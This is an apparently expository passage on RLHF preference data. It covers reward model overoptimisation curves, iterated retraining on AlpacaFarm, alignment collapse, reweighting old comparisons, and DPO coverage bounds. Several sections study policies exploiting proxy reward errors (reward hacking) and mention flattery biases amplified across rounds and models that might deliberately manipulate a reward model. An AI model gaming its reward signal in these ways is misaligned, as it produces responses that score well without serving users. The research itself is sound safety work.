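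Nie and colleagues' reward models did not predict the next round well. On later batches that were not yet in their training data, the models matched raters' choices about 55% to 60% of the time for recorded conversations and 50% to 55% for live chats. Accuracy improved once a batch joined the training data. Near-ties and the removal of easy cues such as length probably explain some of the difficulty. Still, the live-chat results were little better than chance, so a team that kept its old reward model would be training its next system on a signal close to noise for those chats.

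Seven of the eight models released to the public increased users' engagement in week-long trials against the previous baseline. The best ones raised the breadth of engagement by 8.8% and its depth by 19.4%. Each generation changed more than just the comparisons, so these figures don't isolate the value of fresh labels. They measure how much people used the product, and people may spend more time on a chat that does them no good.

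Users of a popular product also provide feedback, without being paid, when they click thumbs-up or continue a conversation. This feedback is always about the current model, and there is a huge amount of it. Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two, the chance that a user continues the conversation and the chance of a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. Paid raters' comparisons remained the main source of reward.

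Contracts largely determine the timing for developers who buy comparisons from outside companies. Lambert describes a typical arrangement that lasts six weeks, with a delivery every week, and says a smaller one costs about $500,000. Developers usually discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They often have to book raters weeks ahead and can't simply postpone the work, so if the model isn't ready, they may have to go on collecting comparisons of responses from a version they don't trust.

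Shorter rounds would keep the labels closer to the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that shorter rounds increase the benefit of periodic retraining but also require developers to train more models.

Social chat is also a favourable case, because a rater can judge a reply after reading a few lines. A model that uses tools may search files, run programs and take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it did the task well. If rating one attempt takes half an hour instead of a minute, the same budget pays for a thirtieth as many comparisons, and those comparisons have to cover a wider range of behaviour. Meta's six-week cycle may therefore be a poor guide to how often tool-using models need fresh labels.

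Little is publicly known about how preference data is collected for the most advanced systems. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with their collection methods. It is also unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than other AI systems.

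## Repeated retraining in simulation, 2025: what to do with old answers

Developers who collect comparisons in rounds end up with answers about behaviour the policy no longer shows. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 answers, while the 2018 Atari team and OpenAI, in its 2019 writing experiments, kept every answer. To compare the two rules with human raters, a team would have to repeat a whole training project several times under each rule and then pay people to judge the results.

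### A large model in place of the raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made such tests affordable by replacing the raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. The gold model answers all the comparisons. A smaller proxy reward model learns from those answers, and the policy trains against the proxy. Researchers can then score any response with both models and measure when overoptimisation begins.

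Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the response it scored higher, and the team held back a tenth for testing.

In one example, a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small proxy reward model picked the answer it scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-$n$, optimises against the reward model without training the language model further.

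| Answers to choose from | Proxy's pick | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer from ten, but from a hundred it picked a wrong one that it scored much higher. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, as the last row shows, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

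### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to those curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The average gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, is then roughly

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. The team chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

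With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning formula gives a true score of 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4. The score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20 and falls to 0.79 by 100. At 148, the policy is no better than when it started. In general, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. If $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, the peak moves from a divergence of 20 to one of 41, and the best true score rises to 2.24. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

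Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How much the number of comparisons matters

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The small dataset didn't contain enough information, so training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

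Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit grows with more data. In their simplified model, the most that a policy can gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores among responses, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can reveal something about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

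If $p$ is 1, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only 9%. With 1,000 comparisons, allowing a divergence above 7.6 doesn't raise the ceiling, so a developer would need more comparisons to benefit from moving the policy further.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The tests used best-of-$n$ and a related reweighting of existing responses. They collected all the comparisons in advance.

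For training in rounds, Gao and colleagues had offered only a calculation. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout, the final score is

$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

In the earlier example, one round that took the policy to a divergence of 100 ended with a score of 0.79. Four rounds covering the same distance would reach 6.3. The calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good near the current policy as the first proxy was near the starting one. The paper leaves this assumption for others to test.

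### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the rounds. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
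2. The gold model picked the better response in each pair.
3. The team trained a new proxy, always starting from the same initial model.
4. The policy trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps, and every 300 steps the team scored its responses to 2,000 other instructions.

They repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times. They deliberately kept the KL penalty weak. At a strength of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 lowers the policy's reward by just 0.02 points, so the policy could move much further from its starting point than the policies in OpenAI's summarisation project.

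In each round, the team could train the proxy on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds. They could also combine proxies from different rounds. An ensemble averages their scores, worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, and weight averaging averages their parameters to make a single model. If three proxies score a response 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the ensemble gives it 1.1 and the worst-case rule gives it −0.5, so a policy gains less by exploiting an error that only some of the proxies make.

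Finally, each round's policy could start from the original model, the previous round's policy, or an interpolation between that policy and the one the previous round started from. Most of the paper's results are curves, and the table describes how they compare after four rounds.

| Choice | Option | True (gold) score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds | Highest, with a clear lead at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
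| | Sample from all rounds | Positive even above 200, but lower than with all comparisons |
| | Latest round only | Positive even above 200, slightly lower than with the sample |
| Reward models | Ensemble average | No significant gain over the latest proxy alone |
| | Worst case | Below keeping all comparisons with small proxies, close to it with larger ones |
| | Weight averaging | Much like the ensemble, with less computing |
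| Starting policy | Original model | Highest and most stable |
| | Interpolation | Rose every round but did not catch up |
| | Previous policy | Average never above zero in rounds three and four |

The first round's policy fell to negative scores once its KL divergence passed about 200. Keeping all the comparisons already gave an advantage in the second round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method.

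The average scores didn't show the whole problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the mismatch grew again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, and it grew fastest in the first round.

The poor results from continuing with the previous policy seem to contradict Gao and colleagues' calculation, which assumes this kind of continuation. But the calculation assumes that each round moves the policy a short distance, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round with almost no penalty. Each later round then started from a policy that had already exploited the previous proxy. The policy's responses also became less varied, which gave later training fewer distinct responses to learn from. A developer who stopped each round before the true score peaked might get better results from continuing.

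The improvement over rounds may not always continue. Wolf and colleagues note that a theorem on repeated retraining guarantees steady convergence if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally satisfy this condition, because a slight change in the reward model can make a very different response score highest.

### Why old answers keep their value

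A preference between two summaries remains true after the policy has stopped writing anything like either of them, though the reward model has to judge similar summaries less often. Hu and colleagues found that questions about abandoned behaviour waste labels, but this finding concerns which answers to buy next. The old answers are already paid for, and keeping them takes only computing time.

The AlpacaFarm results help to separate the benefit of fresh comparisons from the benefit of having more of them. The latest-only dataset in round four had 1,000 comparisons, the same as in round one, yet the policy no longer collapsed at large divergences, so fresh comparisons helped without any increase in number. A sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest-only dataset, while using all 4,000 comparisons brought a big improvement.

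In this experiment, old answers probably helped mainly by adding to the amount of data. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons is smaller than the 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much, though the threshold may differ for other models. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons collected in a single round, so it is unclear how much of the gain required several rounds.

Old comparisons also matter when every policy restarts from the original model, because each round then begins with roughly the behaviour that raters saw in round one, and the reward model has to guide training from there. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) suggests that older data keeps a reward model from forgetting what it first learned. In Meta's social-chat project, Nie and colleagues likewise found that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences, and that newer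 data barely improved predictions about earlier batches.

Discarding old answers makes more sense if the raters' standards have changed, or if the reward model is too small to fit both old and new behaviour. The AlpacaFarm experiments could not test the effect of changing standards because their gold model stayed fixed.

### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated rounds of retraining can make a reward model worse. Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's responses will become training data for the next reward model. If the policy has shifted toward responses that the reward model overrates, the new data will consist largely of such responses, and retraining on them can strengthen the error. Gauthier et al. call this alignment collapse.

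If every reply from the latest policy opens with flattery, each new comparison is between two flattering replies, so raters cannot show that they would prefer a plain one. A reward model trained only on these comparisons has no evidence against flattery. Earlier rounds probably included some pairs with one flattering and one plain reply, and the raters' answers on those pairs could correct the error.

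During policy training, Gauthier and colleagues' remedy penalises responses that would push the next reward model towards overrating the policy. The penalty prevented collapse in small simulations. In rounds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it produced better-aligned responses than standard training. In their small neural-network tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

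Their analysis assumes that each reward model learns only from the current policy's responses, so it doesn't directly contradict the success of keeping all the old data. But when old data is kept, an error may take several rounds to correct. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which kept all comparisons and restarted the policy each round, an unwanted bias grew rapidly for three rounds and was largely suppressed only in the fifth, with some loss of response quality.

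### Adapting a reward model without new labels

If old answers stay true, a developer may be able to adapt the reward model to the new policy without asking anyone anything. Ackermann and colleagues do this by giving each old comparison a weight. They divide the current policy's probability of producing each response by the starting policy's, and multiply the two ratios:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

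The weight doesn't include the probability that a rater prefers A to B, because that probability is the same whichever policy wrote the responses. The method retrains the reward model at intervals during policy training, updating the weights each time. In summarisation and chatbot experiments, this produced better policies than standard training.

The method works less well when the weights are very unequal. In the earlier example, a new kind of response grows from 1% of the policy's output to half of it. Among 1,000 old comparisons, about 20 pair a new-kind response with an old-kind one, and each gets a weight of about 25. The other 980 get about 0.26 each. Those 20 answers carry two-thirds of the total weight, so a few careless ones could distort the reward model. Developers can reduce this risk by making the weights more equal, but the correction is then incomplete. *Aligning LLMs with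 Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) proposes another way to adapt a reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, started from the observation that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses as the policy changes. Their method, MetaRM, trains the reward model to tell the new responses apart:

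1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and nobody labels them.
2. The program makes a small trial change to the reward model that spreads out its scores for those responses.
3. With the trial change in place, it calculates how to improve the reward model's predictions on the original human comparisons.
4. It applies that improvement to the reward model as it was before the trial change.

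This gives more influence to old comparisons that also help distinguish between the new responses. Suppose some old comparisons taught the reward model to prefer accurate summaries and others taught it to prefer polite ones. If the new summaries are all polite but differ in accuracy, the comparisons about accuracy will have more influence.

Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in this way for several rounds. For 100 prompts per task, people then compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

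| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 20 | 44 to 17 | 54 to 30 |
| 2 | 63 to 9 | 65 to 8 | 57 to 31 |
| 3 | 72 to 6 | 69 to 2 | 63 to 22 |
| 4 | 68 to 5 | 65 to 12 | 77 to 16 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69 to 19 |

The best rounds also beat standard reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, by 67 to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries. Results on each task then fell by four to eight points in its last round. With 100 prompts, a drop of that size could be chance, but it happened on all three tasks, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same decline.

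MetaRM cannot supply new information about which response is better. The trial change in step 2 rewards a wide gap between two scores regardless of which response is ahead, so the old comparisons still have to determine which one should score higher. If the reward model learned from those comparisons to prefer longer replies, MetaRM may strengthen that preference even when replies are already too long. Similar scores may also be correct, because responses from a better policy are often nearly tied, as Meta's raters found with Llama 2. Spreading out those scores would exaggerate trivial differences.

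Dou and colleagues report that MetaRM kept its accuracy on held-back comparisons from the original dataset, but this doesn't show that its scores for the new policy's responses were right. The experiments did not include a reward model trained on new human answers, so they don't show how much of the benefit of those answers MetaRM recovers.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

With a gold model, Wolf and colleagues could score 2,000 responses at each of 20 points in a round, or 160,000 over a four-round run. Using human raters for this would be far too expensive, especially with eight repeats of each version.

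The general shape of the results probably carries over to human raters. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human raters preferred summaries optimised moderately against a reward model to those optimised heavily. The specific numbers are less likely to hold. A 410-million-parameter policy is tiny by current standards, and nothing suggests that larger systems will also stop improving after three rounds or collapse at a divergence of 200. Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

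A gold model has coverage limits too. It learned from a finite set of examples, and a policy that has moved far may produce responses unlike any of them. The gold model's score still counts as the truth, even if a person would disagree. In the riddle experiment, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the correct answer, the sponge. The proxy and gold models may also make the same mistakes, which makes the proxy look more reliable than it is.

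People answer less consistently than a gold model that always picks the option with the higher score. Aouad and colleagues simulated this inconsistency by drawing each answer at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed about a third of the 300,000 labels. The best true score still followed nearly the same curve, although the fit was looser. But a bias that most raters share does not cancel out over many comparisons, as random errors tend to.

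## Three possible responses, 2024: how much coverage a training method needs

Experiments with a gold reward model can show that a policy has been optimised too far, but a developer can't use them to predict how much of the policy's possible behaviour the comparisons must cover. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that the coverage needed depends on the training method.

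The paper compares two ways of using the same fixed set of human comparisons. The first fits a reward model and uses it to score the policy's new responses, while the second trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The paper calls the first method "online", although raters never see new responses in either method.

### Coverage as a ratio

The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest ratio between its probability for a response and that response's probability in the data:

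$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $\mu$ the distribution of responses in the data. If a response makes up 1% of the data and 50% of the policy's output, its ratio is 50. If the policy gives a response that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite. Because the formula takes the maximum, one poorly covered response determines the coefficient, however well the data cover the others.

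A developer can require a small coefficient for more or fewer policies:

- *Global coverage* requires it for every possible policy.
- *Local coverage* requires it for every policy within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy.
- *Single-policy coverage* requires it only for the best policy.

Global coverage is far from achievable for text. For any response, there is a possible policy that always gives it, so every response needs a probability of at least $1/C$ in the data. $C$ therefore can't be smaller than the number of possible responses, which is about 10<sup>47</sup> for replies of just ten word fragments.

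### Training a policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It reverses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales. For any policy, one can work out the scores that would make it the best one:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + c$$

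The constant $c$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two scores. The policy's probabilities then predict which response a rater will prefer, and DPO adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the raters' choices. DPO takes much less computation than reinforcement learning because it needs no separate reward model and never samples from the policy.

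Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that gives them 75% and 25% of the time implies scores of $\ln 1.5$ (0.41) and $\ln 0.5$ (−0.69). The difference is $\ln 3$, so the policy predicts that raters will prefer the first response 75% of the time. If they do, the policy fits the data perfectly.

### Where the missing probability goes

The proof that DPO needs global coverage adds a third response, $y_3$, that the reference policy never gives. Song and colleagues present the proof in algebra, but it is easier to follow with numbers. In this example, the other two responses have true rewards of $\ln 1.5$ and $\ln 0.5$, and the data contain no comparisons with $y_3$.

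| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| True reward | 0.41 | −0.69 | unknown |
| Ideal policy | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| DPO policy that underestimates both rewards by 0.1 | 67.9% | 22.6% | 9.5% |

An underestimate of 0.1 multiplies the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, so they now add up to 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$, which could be nonsense or dangerous advice. The reference policy never gives $y_3$, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective that DPO is supposed to maximise falls to negative infinity.

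The comparisons provide even less protection than this example suggests, because they determine only the ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$, which should be 3 to 1. A policy that gives the three responses 3%, 1% and 96% of the time has the right ratio and fits the data equally well. Song and colleagues showed that DPO can fail even under the stronger assumption that it also gets the level of the scores nearly right.

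The same error in a separate reward model would do no harm. If both scores are 0.1 too low, rescaling brings the policy back to 75% and 25%. The third response, $y_3$, stays at zero because its reference probability is zero, and multiplying that by any finite number gives zero. Reinforcement learning also computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy gives, so the penalty would discourage $y_3$ as soon as it appeared. DPO applies its built-in penalty only to responses in the data.

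The proof shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but whether training finds one depends on how the model generalises. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO and reinforcement learning both still made the best response more likely, because what they learned about the features from the rated responses also applied to the unrated ones. In a second simulation, the 500 responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of the unrated half without any evidence about their quality.

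### Two bounds and where they come from

Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest $J$, and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error of the learned scores on responses in the data. Leaving out constants, Song and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) \le C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

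The second bound requires the reward model's scores to stay between $-R$ and $R$. Training against such scores can't take the policy beyond a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. Developers often clip or normalise scores, so the assumption is reasonable for reward models, but DPO's implied scores have no such limit.

Both bounds follow from the same argument. Let $e(y)$ be the true reward of a response minus its learned score, and let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy. By the learned scores, no policy beats $\hat\pi$, so if $\pi^*$ is truly better, the difference must come from errors in the scores:

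$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi^*,\; B \sim \hat\pi}\,[\,e(A) - e(B)\,]$$

The average on the right can't exceed the root mean square of the same quantity. The two policies give $A$ and $B$ at most $C$ times as often as the data do, so any pair is at most $C^2$ times as likely under the policies as in the data. The mean squared error on the policies' pairs is therefore at most $C^2$ times the mean squared error on pairs from the data. Taking square roots shows that the average is at most $C$ times the root mean squared error on the data.

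With a root mean squared error of 0.05 and a coefficient of 50, the policy could fall up to 2.5 points short of the best one. This worst case occurs when the errors fall on exactly the responses that the policy favours, though overoptimisation makes that more likely.

The mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so its square root shrinks only with the square root of that number. If the coverage coefficient doubles, a developer needs four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee.

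### Why a KL limit is weak protection

A limit on the KL divergence keeps the local coefficient finite for ordinary language models, but it can still be enormous. Suppose the reference policy gives some response once in a million times and training raises that to 10%. The KL divergence is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.000001} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.999999} \approx 1.06$$

The ratio for that response is 100,000. The divergence of 1.06 is small by practical standards, since OpenAI's final summarisation policy in 2020 had a divergence of 18.0. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty for the change would be about 0.05 points. Yet a dataset of 1,000 comparisons drawn from the reference policy would have only a 0.2% chance of containing the response.

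The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio, weighted by how often the policy gives the response. Doubling the limit to 2.1 would allow the same 10% share for a response with a ratio of about 4 billion. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and their second theorem is useful only if the local coefficient happens to be fairly small.

A response that appears too rarely in the data can also cause problems. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that Song and colleagues' counterexample relies on events whose probability approaches zero, and offer a counterexample with a realistic chance of happening. The starting model chooses equally often among three options, and the data contain many comparisons of a good option but only one of a bad option. If the true rewards differ by 1, a rater will prefer the bad option 27% of the time. If the rater does so in that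 single comparison, DPO learns that the bad option is better.

Rashidinejad and Tian proved that, for a dataset of any size, there are such cases where the trained policy has at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 points of reward on a scale from 0 to 1. (The 10% comes from multiplying a 37% chance that the rare option appears exactly once by a 27% chance that it wins.) The policy can't move far from the starting model in these cases, so limiting the distance doesn't prevent the mistake. Training can also make a good starting model worse if a good option appears once and loses by chance.

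### Pessimism

A developer who can't collect more data can lower each score by its margin of error. Theorists call this pessimism. Suppose a reward model gives a familiar response 1.0, with a margin of error of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one 1.5, with a margin of 1.0. Ordinary training favours the unfamiliar response. A pessimistic method scores the familiar response at 0.9 and the unfamiliar one at 0.5, so it favours the familiar one.

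Pessimism reduces the coverage that a developer needs. In the argument for the two bounds, a trained policy can fall short of the best policy because the reward model underrates the best one or overrates the trained one. If every score is a safe underestimate, the reward model can't overrate the trained policy, so the data only have to cover the best policy.

Xiong and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for a reward model that adds up a fixed set of features with learned weights. The margin is large when a response differs from a reference point in ways that the compared responses rarely differed from each other. In one version, the method subtracts a margin for the policy's overall behaviour, and the reference point is the starting policy's average behaviour. The starting policy then has a margin of zero, so the trained policy should be at least as good, even if the data cover very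 little.

The margin is hard to compute for a large neural network. Song and colleagues describe an earlier pessimistic method for preference data as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models. They suspect that the KL penalty isn't a strong enough form of pessimism to make single-policy coverage sufficient. Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models could replace the margin, but it misses errors that all the models share. Pessimism, like a strong KL penalty, also discourages unfamiliar responses that are better.

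### HyPO: a penalty on the policy's own responses

Song and colleagues tested hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), a remedy that needs no new labels. It trains on the old comparisons with DPO, but also samples responses from the current policy and applies a KL penalty to them. In the three-response example, the penalty would act on $y_3$ as soon as the policy began to produce it.

The researchers trained two sizes of the Pythia language model to summarise Reddit posts, with three runs each, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. They also trained part of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, on a public preference dataset.

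| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B: MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

HyPO clearly kept the summarisers closer to the reference policy. The evidence that it improved the summaries is weaker, because the smaller model's win rate varied by about 2.5 points between runs with either method. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the chat model had scored 8.10 before this training, so HyPO preserved its ability, while DPO reduced it. The chat version of HyPO also penalised long responses, which may explain some of its advantage.

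Because of the extra sampling, HyPO took 18 hours on the chat data, while DPO took three. HyPO's summaries also scored below published results for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory doesn't fully explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### How fresh labels change the requirement

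HyPO and pessimism limit the coverage coefficient by keeping the policy near the data. Collecting fresh labels lowers it by adding responses from the current policy to the data. In a new batch drawn from that policy, every response has a ratio of 1, including any that had a ratio of 50 in the old data.

Xiong and colleagues analysed training that proceeds in rounds and keeps all earlier answers. In each new pair, one response comes from the latest policy. The other response can come from the reference policy if the original dataset already covers the best policy well. Otherwise it comes from a second policy, which the method chooses because its responses would reduce uncertainty.

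The analysis uses a standard limit on how often a learner can be surprised. Suppose the reward depends on $d$ features. A comparison is surprising if its responses differ in a way that earlier comparisons hardly tested, so that a reward model could fit all the old answers and still be badly wrong about the new one. Once raters have answered it, that kind of difference is no longer new, so the number of surprising comparisons has a limit roughly proportional to $d$. With 100 features and the simplest settings, the limit is about 390, even if there are 10<sup>47</sup> possible responses.

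A large language model doesn't have 100 fixed features, so the figure is a poor guide to real labelling budgets. But it explains why learning in rounds can work. Raters don't have to see every response if their judgements of one also apply to others, and new rounds can focus on differences that matter for the current policy.

### Testing coverage against other explanations

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether better coverage explains why training on a policy's own responses works better than training on a fixed dataset. They used four public preference datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and relabelled every comparison with a gold model of 11 billion parameters.

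The offline version trained a smaller policy directly on these comparisons, using a method closely related to DPO. The online version first trained a proxy preference model on the same comparisons. The proxy then labelled pairs of responses from the current policy, and the policy trained on those pairs with the same method. Although the proxy never received fresh labels, the online policies did better at almost any given KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

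If online training's advantage came from seeing a wider range of responses, an offline policy should catch up when trained on the same responses. Tang and colleagues therefore saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 in total, and trained a new policy on them in random order. It did little better than the ordinary offline policy on three of the datasets, but came much closer to the online result on the chat data. With the pairs in their original order, the new policy went through the same updates as the online one, so the order made the difference. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply with more.

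Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone can't explain the gap, which rules out the idea that the online policy wins simply because its data are more varied. This doesn't contradict the theorems of Song and colleagues, because the saved pairs covered the successful online policy, whereas DPO and similar methods need coverage of every policy. Training on shuffled pairs could still move probability to responses that none of the pairs contained. In the original order, each batch came from roughly the current policy, so a response that had started to appear too often would soon turn up in a pair.

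The quality of the responses didn't explain the gap either. The team built another dataset from pairs of responses written by the best online policies and labelled by the gold model. Offline training on this dataset produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better with responses similar to those the starting model already gave. A dataset can therefore be accurately labelled and full of good responses but still be unsuitable for training a particular policy.

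Accuracy on fixed comparisons was also a poor guide to response quality. When used to predict preferences, the offline policies got about 60% to 70% of the original comparisons right. The online policies got fewer than half right but wrote better responses. Under every method, even the winning responses in the data became less likely during training, so the lost probability had to go to responses outside the data, as in the three-response example. This helps if the model generalises well and finds better responses there, but the comparisons can't be used to check whether it has.

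### What an old reward model cannot add

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) raises a more basic objection. All the information about people's preferences is in the comparisons. Fitting a reward model can lose some of that information, and scoring new responses with it can't add any. By this argument, reinforcement learning against an old reward model should have no advantage over DPO.

The paper proves that the two methods have the same set of best solutions regardless of coverage, if training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same scoring functions. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they limit the reward model's scores. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_3$ once in a million times. If a reward model scored $y_3$ at 11.6, reinforcement learning would also produce a policy that gives it 9.5% of the time, and no comparison of $y_1$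 with $y_2$ could show that the score is wrong. A limit on scores prevents this only if it is low enough. With a $\beta$ of 0.05 and the true rewards scaled down to match, a score of 0.58 would produce the same 9.5%.

Despite the equivalence, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found a large practical gap. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the old reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the online version beat the human-written summaries 56.1% of the time, compared with 49.7% for ordinary DPO with the same human data and number of training steps. Starting online training from the DPO model instead raised its win rate to 59.3%.

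The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn its task from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are best for some fairly simple reward. Two further tests support this explanation. The gain from online training shrank to about one percentage point when the summaries were only two words long, which made writing about as easy as judging. The gain disappeared when the score depended on how closely a summary matched a hidden reference text, which made judging as hard as writing.

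Sampling from the policy thus helps developers use the rater labels they already have, but only new labels can fill gaps in that data. If the policy gives $y_3$ 9.5% of the time and raters compare 1,000 random pairs of its responses, about 172 pairs will contain $y_3$ and one of the other two responses.

### One judgment for a long task

The three-response example treats a whole response as a single choice. A further problem arises when an AI system carries out a task in many steps, because a rater may judge only the final result. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) worked out how much this hinders learning from a fixed dataset. In their basic setting, the reward for a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its $H$ steps.

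Their pessimistic method estimates the hidden reward of each step from the totals. With $n$ trajectories, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it falls short of the best policy by at most

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

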